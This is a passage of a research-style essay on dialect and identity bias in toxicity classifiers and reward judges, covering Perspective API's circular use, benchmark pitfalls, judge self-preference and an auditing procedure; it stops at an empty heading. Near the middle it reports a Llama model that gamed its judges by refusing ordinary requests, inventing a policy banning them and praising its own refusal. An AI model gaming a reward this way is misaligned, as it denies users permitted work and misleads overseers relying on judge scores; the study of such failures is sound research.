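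In a second test, which didn't use this classifier, Ovalle and colleagues took 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they named and calculated each sentence's implicit reward. In seven of the eight DPO models, the sentence about transgender or nonbinary people had the higher reward in 58% to 92% of pairs. In the eighth, the split was about even. Since the implicit reward measures how training changed a model's probabilities, this is direct evidence that preference training favored stigmatizing sentences about one group over the same sentences about the other. It doesn't show that the models would write such sentences often.

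### Dialect prejudice in finished models

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The team gave 12 language models texts in African American English (AAE) or mainstream English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. For example, they asked whether a person who says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" is intelligent, then asked the same question with "I am so happy".

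The models associated AAE with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". They matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. A single feature, such as habitual "be" or a missing copula, was enough to produce negative associations. The team also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or unusual spelling couldn't explain the results.

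When the team asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two model families trained with human feedback. Their strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, while those with AAE were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it.

This is good evidence that a model can still be prejudiced against a dialect after preference training, but not that the prejudice came from a reward model. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had the same negative associations without any training on human feedback. Pretraining is a more likely source, and preference training failed to correct the problem.

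*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested which variety of English models choose when completing a tweet. Six models were given the start of a tweet, such as "But I ain't doing no dishes", and chose between two endings, "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". On 2,000 test pairs, they chose the mainstream ending 76% to 89% of the time after a mainstream opening, but the AAE ending only 30% to 44% of the time after an AAE opening. One model, Gemma 3, did better on the larger set of tweets, choosing the AAE ending after 63% of AAE openings.

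The preference for mainstream English was strongest in sentences with features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Translating the tweets also changed the sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) for 15% to 53% of them, depending on the model. Translation errors explained only a small part of these changes.

We would expect these results if reward models had taught the six models to write mainstream English. But like the perplexity results, they come only from models that had already had instruction training, so they can't rule out web text as the source. Elle found that nine pretrained models with no preference training already predicted AAE worse than mainstream English. Their average loss was 0.56 higher on AAE versions of the same problems, making their perplexity about 1.75 times as high. So at least part of the gap exists before a reward model is involved.

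Dialect doesn't always lead to stricter treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that one open model refused requests less often when the instruction was in African American English than when the user claimed to be Black. The study used only one artificial instruction per dialect, and nearly all the "refusals" it counted were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

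### Do AAE speakers want replies in AAE?

Speakers of African American English (AAE) do not always want a chatbot to use it, according to the few studies on the question. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites Sandoval and colleagues, who found that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE, and Basoah and colleagues, who found that Black users can be hurt when a model "corrects" their writing.

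These findings are compatible, because replying to someone is different from editing what they wrote. A user who writes in AAE may want an ordinary answer in mainstream English, as many people do from a bank or a doctor. The same user may object if they ask a model to fix a typo and it also removes every habitual "be". A user who asks for song lyrics or dialogue in AAE needs a model that can write it well.

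When a question is in AAE, a reward model that prefers a reply in mainstream English is therefore not necessarily wrong. Many AAE speakers may prefer that reply too, particularly when the alternative is as unnatural as the rule-generated text in *Rejected Dialects*. The preference is an error when the user asked for AAE, or when it leads the reward model to favor a worse answer. The reward model tests covered here didn't include prompts that asked for a reply in AAE.

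AAE speakers may disagree about which variety they want to read, but none of them benefits from a reward model that is worse at choosing the better of two answers when they write in AAE. The 4-point drop in accuracy may therefore be more serious than the preference for mainstream replies, if it also occurs with AAE that people actually write.

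## Why can standard evaluations miss the damage?

Developers often measure toxicity with the same classifier they used to reduce it, or with a similar one. If that classifier wrongly flags harmless text, a model that stops writing such text gets a better score. Most toxicity tests also don't check whether the model has lost anything useful. A developer can therefore make a model worse at a dialect and see only that its toxicity score improved.

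### How a judge's errors become successes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs. Of these, 50 are toxic (40 overtly and 10 covertly), 100 are harmless and in African American English (AAE), and 850 are harmless and in mainstream English. A judge flags 90% of the overt toxicity, 20% of the covert toxicity, 30% of the harmless AAE and 2% of the harmless mainstream English.

The table compares this model with two altered versions. The first writes harmless mainstream English wherever the original wrote AAE. The second replaces half of the original's overtly toxic outputs with harmless mainstream English.

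| | Original | Stops writing AAE | Halves overt toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged outputs | 85 | 57 | 67 |

When the model stops producing African American English, the number of flags falls by a third, although the model is just as toxic as before. It also scores better than the model that produces 20 fewer toxic outputs.

Any grader with this bias would produce the same ranking, whether or not the developer had used it in training. But using the same grader for training and evaluation makes the problem more likely, because training pushes the model towards outputs the grader scores well, including those it scores well by mistake. A grader that made no mistakes would count 50 toxic outputs in each of the first two models, so its scores would neither reward the loss of AAE nor reveal it.

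Using the same judge to select outputs and to evaluate them can make even a worthless judge look effective. Suppose a judge flags 5% of texts at random, but always scores the same text the same way. A system writes up to four drafts and returns the first one that the judge doesn't flag. It returns a flagged text only if all four drafts are flagged, so the flag rate falls from one output in 20 to one in 160,000, even though the outputs are no less toxic.

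### The loop around Perspective API

Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the research on toxicity became circular in this way, because so much of it relied on Perspective. They describe a loop with three steps:

1. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets.
2. They trained models on those labels, then tested the models against Perspective's scores or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.
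3. They used Perspective to grade the language models built with its own labels.

The survey covered 29 papers that filtered training data with Perspective, 61 that evaluated language models with it, 83 that tested Perspective itself, 50 that studied online discussion and 18 critiques. These add up to 241, the size of the survey, so the team seems to have counted each paper only once. The survey therefore shows that Perspective was common in both filtering and evaluation, but not how many projects used it for both.

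The researchers acknowledge that their position paper's case for the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the survey. They didn't measure how much Perspective's errors grow as they pass around the loop. Welbl and colleagues, for example, used Perspective for both jobs but also asked people to rate the outputs, which showed how many of its remaining flags were false positives.

### RealToxicityPrompts

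By 2023 RealToxicityPrompts had become the standard toxicity test for language models, as Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew. It doesn't test whether a model can talk about different identities, though Vasserman also warned that removing too much toxic training data could leave a model unable to talk about some of them.

Gehman and colleagues built the benchmark from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as the prompt. A prompt counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or higher. The benchmark therefore uses Perspective's scores to help select the prompts, to label them as toxic or non-toxic, and to grade what models write next.

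The benchmark has two main metrics, both based on 25 continuations of each prompt:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%.

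Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, which makes sense if a single abusive reply can do harm. But the judge can make a mistake on any of the 25. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless continuations, independently of each other, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a measured toxicity probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁵, which is 40% if *f* is 2% and 72% if *f* is 5%. Real errors cluster on certain prompts, which makes the effect smaller. Still, a judge that flags harmless AAE slightly more often than harmless mainstream English could make a model look much more toxic when it writes in AAE.

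Perspective may also be less reliable on machine-written text, which the benchmark uses it to grade. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. The correlation was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

### Why a judge tells us less as training succeeds

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes less informative as toxicity becomes rarer. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs.

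| Toxic outputs | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flags, as a share of outputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 190 | 6.4% | 70% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 2.9% | 31% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 199 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 2.1% | 4% |

Between the first row and the last, toxicity falls by 98%, but the flag rate falls by only two-thirds. Removing the last ten toxic outputs would lower the flag rate to 2%. To get below that, a developer has to make the model write less of the harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. If much of that text is in AAE or mentions gay people, the easiest way to improve the score is to make the model use AAE or mention gay people less often.

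In practice, the share of correct flags would probably be even lower, because the toxic outputs that remain after training tend to be the kind the judge misses.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit with image generators in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same model on datasets containing between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images. On prompts meant to draw out unsafe images, a safety classifier flagged 18% of outputs from the model trained on the cleanest data and 29% from the model trained on the largest share of unsafe images. On ordinary prompts, it flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of outputs for every model, with no clear pattern. The team attributes these flags to classifier noise. If they are right, the test could easily miss a small real difference between the models on these prompts.

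### A judge that changes over time

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without announcing every update. To test how much this matters, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored old texts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" reports a February 2023 rescoring of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

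Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. The newer version lowered the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" from 0.84 to 0.11 and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02, so it was better in at least some respects. But a developer who had filtered training data with the old version at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed both texts, and they would still be missing from that data after the classifier was retrained.

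One of the largest increases was in the score of a prompt with habitual "be", which rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The prompt also contains an unusually spelled swearword, which the newer version may have learned to recognize.

Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that includes prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar scores that a small change could move one several places. The least toxic models barely moved, so the ranking was unreliable mostly in the middle and at the bottom.

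Retraining a classifier can also create a false appearance of progress. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and score only their own method with the current version. If the current version gives lower toxicity scores, the new method will look better even if it does nothing. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

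### What happens when Perspective closes?

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, no one will be able to score a new model with Perspective and compare it with published results. It will also be impossible to check an old result by rescoring the outputs, or by scoring matched sentences in AAE and mainstream English to see whether dialect affected it.

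Some of Perspective's scores will survive. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a new judge with Perspective, but only on those texts. Projects can also save their own scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study that still used Perspective to grade GPT-2, stored every Perspective response and listed bias against AAE among its limitations.

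The closure will stop people from using Perspective to grade new models, but Perspective's influence will last in the datasets it filtered and labelled, and may also last in its replacements. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw published, and so inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### Do language-model judges break the circle?

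The obvious replacement for the classifier as judge is a language model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes using one language model to check another as already a default method of AI oversight. This helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes from the classifier used in training, and language models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy. A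 large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's answers, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

A judge can also favor a model that learned from its writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on replies written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had related language models compare the copies. They measured the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If the student's own judge gave it 60% and the other judge 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess 20%.

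| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself been trained on the judge's replies | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the judge's only role in training a student model was choosing between replies for preference training, its excess preference for that student was 5.2%. The effect isn't universal, since it was close to zero in a comparison between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. These tests measured general quality, not harm.

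There is less evidence on safety judgments, and it is more mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to judge a reply about child safety unacceptable if it came from their own model family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign of such favoritism in judgments of mental health conversations. But for five of the eight models tested, its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed about what was harmful only close to 50% of the time. Choosing a different judge could therefore change the results a great deal, even without favoritism.

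Not all judges favor their own replies in more general tests either. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own replies, nine favored other models' replies, and three showed almost no preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

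Some developers deliberately use separate judges for training and grading. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trained models with Qwen3Guard and graded their safety with Llama Guard 3. This is better than using one judge for both, but the two judges may still make the same errors. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, both judges flagged mentions of transgender people far more often than mentions of cisgender people. To the extent that this gap is an error and not a reaction to sexual content, Llama Guard would also give a better safety rating to a model that learned from Qwen3Guard to avoid the subject.

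A separate judge does catch some failures. Friedrich and colleagues had used one classifier both to filter images and to grade the results, so they graded the outputs again with three others. The classifiers' flag rates differed by a factor of about two, but the main models ranked in the same order under all four. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from one classifier's quirks.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a separate judge is useful but has limits. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, then trained language models against the small judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually reached the top score of 9 from these judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A developer who graded only with the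 training judge would have seen near-perfect results and missed the decline.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the scores given by gpt-oss-120b also rose. But one Llama model got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that banned them, and praising its own refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so they may share a weakness. The researchers discovered the strategy by reading the Llama model's replies.

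## How can a judge be audited before a model is trained on it?

A team can audit a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who understand the text, then optimizing a small model against the judge and checking what changes. Researchers have tried most of the eight steps below separately, but nobody appears to have tested whether training on a judge that passes all of them gives a model better dialect coverage.

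| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the harm, the use and the threshold, and fix the judge's version | Researchers have documented what goes wrong without it |
| 2. Sample real text, including natural dialect writing | Real comments have exposed bias that artificial sentences missed; sampling the policy's own outputs is an inference |
| 3. Get labels from speakers of the dialect | Information about dialect changes people's labels, but no study has followed better labels through to a trained model |
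| 4. Report both error rates for each group | Standard statistics |
| 5. Run functional tests and matched pairs | Both have exposed errors in widely used judges |
| 6. Separate dialect bias from a reaction to odd spelling | One study, using machine-written dialect |
| 7. Optimize against the judge on a small scale | Studies of general quality suggest a need for it; untested for dialect |
| 8. Grade with an independent judge, against limits set in advance | Independent judges have caught failures in general quality; untested for dialect |

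### Define the harm and fix the judge

Before seeing any results, the team writes down which harm the judge should detect, where in training it will act and what threshold it will use. Without a definition of the harm, nobody can tell whether a verdict is wrong. Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective API's scores for congressional tweets with people's labels for political incivility and found that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Perspective might still measure toxicity well, but it would be a poor judge of incivility.

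The measurements that matter most in an audit depend on how the judge will be used. A filter applies a threshold to the judge's scores, so the error rates at that threshold matter most. A reward based on the raw score has no threshold, so a small average difference in score between dialects can change the policy even if the judge never flags anything.

The judge also has to stay the same between the audit and the training run. A team can save a copy of an open judge. Perspective's users couldn't choose a version, so they could have audited one and trained on another. With a hosted judge, a team can save the scores of a few hundred texts and rescore them just before training to check whether the judge has changed.

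### Sample the text that the judge will score

The team should sample from the training corpus to audit a filter, because that is the text a filter scores. A reward judge scores the policy's replies, so its audit sample should also include replies, some to prompts written in African American English (AAE) and some to prompts that ask for AAE.

Artificial sentences are cheaper than labelled real comments, but they can make a judge look better than it is. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares two versions of Perspective, one from before and one from after Jigsaw added training data to reduce bias against identity mentions. The team tested both on 77,000 artificial sentences and on 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which crowdworkers had labelled for the identities they mentioned.

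The real comments revealed more bias than the artificial sentences. The newer version was clearly better on the artificial sentences and, for most groups, on real comments of under 100 characters, but it had changed much less across real comments of all lengths. A team that tested only short artificial sentences would have overestimated the improvement.

Programs that detect African American English (AAE) rely partly on words that harm classifiers also react to, so AAE speakers should confirm that the sampled texts are in AAE. The mainstream texts should cover similar subjects, or the audit can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of topic.

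Harmful text is rare, so teams often label extra texts that the judge flagged and then have to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a judge flags 12% of texts in African American English, and a team labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. Labellers find that 400 of the flagged texts and 490 of the unflagged ones are harmless.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected for the 12% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 400 / 890 = 45% | 0.096 / 0.958 = 10% |
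| False negative rate | 10 / 110 = 9% | 0.0176 / 0.0416 = 42% |

The corrected column weights the flagged texts to represent 12% of the corpus and the unflagged texts to represent 88%. The uncorrected figures greatly exaggerate over-flagging and leave out most of the missed harm. Even the corrected 42% is uncertain, because it depends on only ten harmful texts among the unflagged ones. Sampling error in that count alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 29% to 57%.

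### Ask speakers of the dialect

If labellers make the same mistake as the judge, the audit will count the mistake as a correct judgment. Labellers who speak a dialect are less likely to misread it, though they can disagree about what is harmful.

Labelling errors can also make false positive rates appear to differ between dialects when they don't. Suppose a judge flags 6% of harmless texts and 70% of harmful ones in both dialects. If 1% of the mainstream texts labelled harmless are really harmful, but 5% of the AAE ones are, the measured false positive rates will be 6.6% for mainstream texts and 9.2% for AAE texts.

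Several people should label each text, and the team should keep every label instead of only the majority vote. It can then report the judge's errors separately for texts the labelers agreed on and texts they disagreed on. Flags on text that every labeler considers harmless are stronger evidence against the judge than flags on disputed text.

The audit's results also depend on what annotators are asked. Stranisci and colleagues asked theirs whether they would remove each text. That question suits a filter, but an annotator may want to keep a harmful text because it has some other value. To measure error rates, the team auditing the judge should also ask whether each text meets the team's written definition of harm.

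### Count both kinds of error for each group

The team now calculates each group's false positive and false negative rates, with a 95% confidence interval for each rate. Stranisci and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples and rates close to zero, for their flag rates. When they measured agreement between judges, they resampled whole documents instead of single sentences. Sentences from the same document tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

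Error rates depend on the threshold, but Borkan and colleagues propose several measures that don't. Three of them use the AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For any group of texts, such as those that mention gay people, the "background" is all other texts.

- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless texts within the group. A low value means the judge can't tell them apart.
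- Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmful background texts with harmless texts from the group. A low value points to over-flagging of the group.
- Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless background texts with harmful texts from the group. A low value points to missed harm.

The next table gives results for artificial sentences containing three identity words. The first three columns of figures are for the original version of Perspective, and the last is for the newer one.

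| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | BPSN AUC, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The original version's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. No single threshold could have worked for both kinds of sentence. A developer who looked only at the first column would have missed this problem and thought the original version worked almost perfectly.

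All three AUCs can miss a bias that matters in reward training. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, every text from a group scored slightly too high, but harmful texts still outscored nearly all harmless ones, so all three AUCs were at least 0.99. A fourth measure, the average equality gap, detected the shift. It compares group texts with background texts that have the same label, and runs from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means that neither set tends to score higher. Here it was 0.42, so a harmless text from the group outscored a harmless background text 92% of the time.

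That shift would affect reward training, though it would never change the decisions of a filter with a well-placed threshold. For a reward judge, the team should therefore also report the average score difference between matching texts, divided by the planned KL penalty weight, β.

### When equal error rates are out of reach

A judge usually can't both have the same error rates for every group and be calibrated for each one. Calibration here means, for example, that 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are harmful, whichever group they concern. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove this conflict for average scores. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) states it for false positives and false negatives.

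The proof for average scores is short. If a judge is calibrated for a group, its average score for the group equals the share of texts that are harmful, *p*. Let *h* be the average score of the harmful texts and *s* the average score of the harmless ones. Then

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*s* = *p*, and so *s* = (1 − *h*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose two groups have the same *h* and *s* but different values of *p*. The equation can hold for both only if *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, which means the judge is perfect.

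A related formula shows how large the conflict can be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, take it from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Of the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Suppose a judge misses 20% of the toxic comments in both groups, and 80% of its flags are right in both. Its false positive rate, the share of non-toxic comments it flags, must then be 1.7% for all comments and 7.9% for those that mention gay or lesbian people. If the false positive rate were instead 1.7% for both, and the judge still missed 20% of the toxic comments, 95% of its flags on comments that mention gay or lesbian people would be right, compared with 80% overall.

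Bell and colleagues point out that few people need exact equality. They find that many models can satisfy all three conditions to within a small margin, even when harm is moderately more common in one group than another. If the rates of harm in the example above were 8% and 10%, the false positive rates would be 1.7% and 2.2%, a gap a team might well accept. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that a judge can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to perfect or the groups have similar rates of harm. The conflict is therefore minor when those rates are similar and becomes serious as they diverge.

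When a team has to choose between error rates and calibration, error rates matter more for most training uses because they determine how much harmless text each group loses. Calibration matters more when someone treats the score as a probability.

The team should first check that the difference in harm between dialects is real. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the dialect. A developer using the original labels could have attributed unequal error rates to a difference in harm that came partly from crowdworkers misreading the tweets.

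### Test one ability at a time

A functional test is a set of short texts that checks one ability, such as recognizing when a reply quotes hate speech to object to it. HateCheck contains 29 of these tests, chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society. Some tests contain hateful text and others contain harmless text with similar words, so a judge that relies on keywords will fail at least one kind.

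A judge that fails a functional test has a specific weakness, but passing is weaker evidence, because the test sentences are short and clear. The tests may also leave out the problem a team cares about. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the tests to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. To audit a judge for dialect bias, the team would need to write its own tests for features such as habitual "be" and the missing copula.

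These audit tests should be kept out of the judge's training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found in *Checking HateCheck* that a classifier trained on some of the HateCheck tests improved mainly on similar tests and got worse at ordinary hate speech detection. A high score on a public test may therefore mean only that the developer trained the judge on that test.

Matched pairs are the most direct test of dialect bias. Each pair expresses the same meaning in AAE and in mainstream English, so a difference in score must come from the wording. AAE speakers should write the pairs, because Mire and colleagues got different results from AAE that people wrote and AAE that software rules produced. The team can analyze the verdicts with McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the judge flagged one version and not the other. If dialect made no difference, the AAE version would be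 the flagged one in about half of those pairs.

### Is it the dialect or the spelling?

A judge that scores African American English (AAE) as more harmful might be reacting to the dialect itself or to any text that looks unusual. These problems need different remedies, so an audit should distinguish them. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) made this distinction in *Not Safe for All* for filters that block harmful requests to image generators.

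The team started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in mainstream English. They used GPT-5.4 to translate each one into African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts. They then ran three text filters on all of them: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation service.

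For the comparison, they added random typos to the mainstream prompts by replacing, deleting or swapping letters. A few typos would change a prompt less than a full translation would, so they used CLIP, a model that represents a text as a list of numbers, to measure how far each translation was from its original. They then adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt was about as far from the original as the translation was, and averaged the results over five random sets of typos.

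The bias gap is the change in the flag rate caused by the dialect minus the change caused by the typos. The table gives the results for AAE. Every column of figures after the first is in percentage points.

| Filter and prompts | Flagged in mainstream English | Change in AAE | Change with typos | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6% | +16.5 | −3.8 | +20.2 |
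| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | +15.1 | −3.6 | +18.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation, harmless | 0.2% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation, harmful | 30.0% | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in mainstream English, but typos had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that it wasn't simply reacting to odd spelling. For example, it scored a prompt about a boy on a skateboard at 0.05 in mainstream English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

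OpenAI's service had the opposite problem and missed more harm in AAE. It also caught 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German. A team that measured only over-flagging would not have detected either gap.

Typos sometimes mattered, although Kim and colleagues describe their effect as negligible. Typos account for nearly three-quarters of LatentGuard's extra flags on harmless AAE prompts and about 60% of the drop in how much harm OpenAI's service caught in Jamaican English (2.8 of 4.6 points). Without the control for typos, the team would have attributed much of both changes to dialect.

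The control works less well on harmful prompts, because a typo can garble the word that triggers the filter. In one published example, typos turned "grotesque" into "grotgsque", and the prompt's score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. Subtracting a drop like that makes the bias gap larger than the dialect's own effect, as it does for NSFW-T and LatentGuard in the table. An auditor could avoid this by leaving the harmful words intact.

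The translations also changed more than grammar. In the skateboard prompt, a "dynamic jump trick" became a "sick jump trick and stuff", and "sick" might raise a score in any dialect. The largest bias gap, 28.3 points, was for harmless prompts in Chicano English. The average CLIP similarity between those translations and their originals was 0.61, only slightly higher than the 0.56 between different prompts from the same category.

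To check the translations, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them back into mainstream English. An automatic comparison found that 98.5% of the results had the same content as the originals. But translating a prompt back can also remove a word like "sick", so this check could miss the problem. The team acknowledges that no native speakers wrote or reviewed the dialect prompts. Their method is worth copying, but with pairs written by people who speak the dialect.

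The study also offers some evidence that a filter's bias can reach a model's output. Without safeguards, the image generator produced about equally harmful images for prompts in every dialect. With PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, 20% of the images for harmless mainstream prompts drifted far from the request, compared with 44% for AAE. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, had this effect on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect. The drift may include ordinary loss of quality as well as censorship.

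### Put the judge under pressure

The tests so far use a fixed set of texts, but training favors any output the judge scores highly, including kinds that are too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose the judge wrongly scores one output in 10,000 0.5 higher than the rest because of its form. A sample of 750 outputs has only a 7% chance of containing one. Under the KL formula given earlier, with β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of such outputs by exp(10), or about 22,000, so their share would grow from 0.01% to 69%.

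Evidence from reward models supports testing a judge under optimization. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a fixed set of questions, then used each to pick the best of 16 drafts on other tasks. The two results had a correlation of 0.87, but the fixed test predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as they matched the policy being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different language model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score on a fixed test is necessary but not sufficient.

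Scores on fixed tests don't always predict how well a judge selects responses either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for reward models that adapt to individual users. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-*n* results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Both studies measured general usefulness or fit to a user's preferences, so it is an inference that dialect bias can also differ between a fixed test and optimization.

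Best-of-*n* selection is the easier test to run because it needs no training. The team generates 64 drafts for each prompt, then has the judge pick the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. For each number of drafts, the team measures how many of the chosen replies are in AAE and has people label which are harmful. If the share of AAE keeps falling after harm has stopped falling, stronger optimization is only making the dialect rarer.

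The team then trains two copies of a small model, one with the judge and one without. Everything else stays the same, since other parts of training can also reduce dialect coverage. It compares the copies on three measures:

- The share of replies in AAE, on prompts that ask for AAE. Many speakers prefer mainstream replies to ordinary questions, so a fall there would be harder to interpret.
- Loss on text from each group. A model can avoid writing in a dialect while its loss looks normal, so this can't replace the first measure.
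- Harm as rated by people, including speakers of the dialect. The judge's own score can't show whether the judge is right.

A short run may not optimize hard enough to reveal a bias that the full run would amplify. The team can allow for this by training the small model to a larger KL divergence from its starting point than it plans for the real model.

### Set the limits in advance

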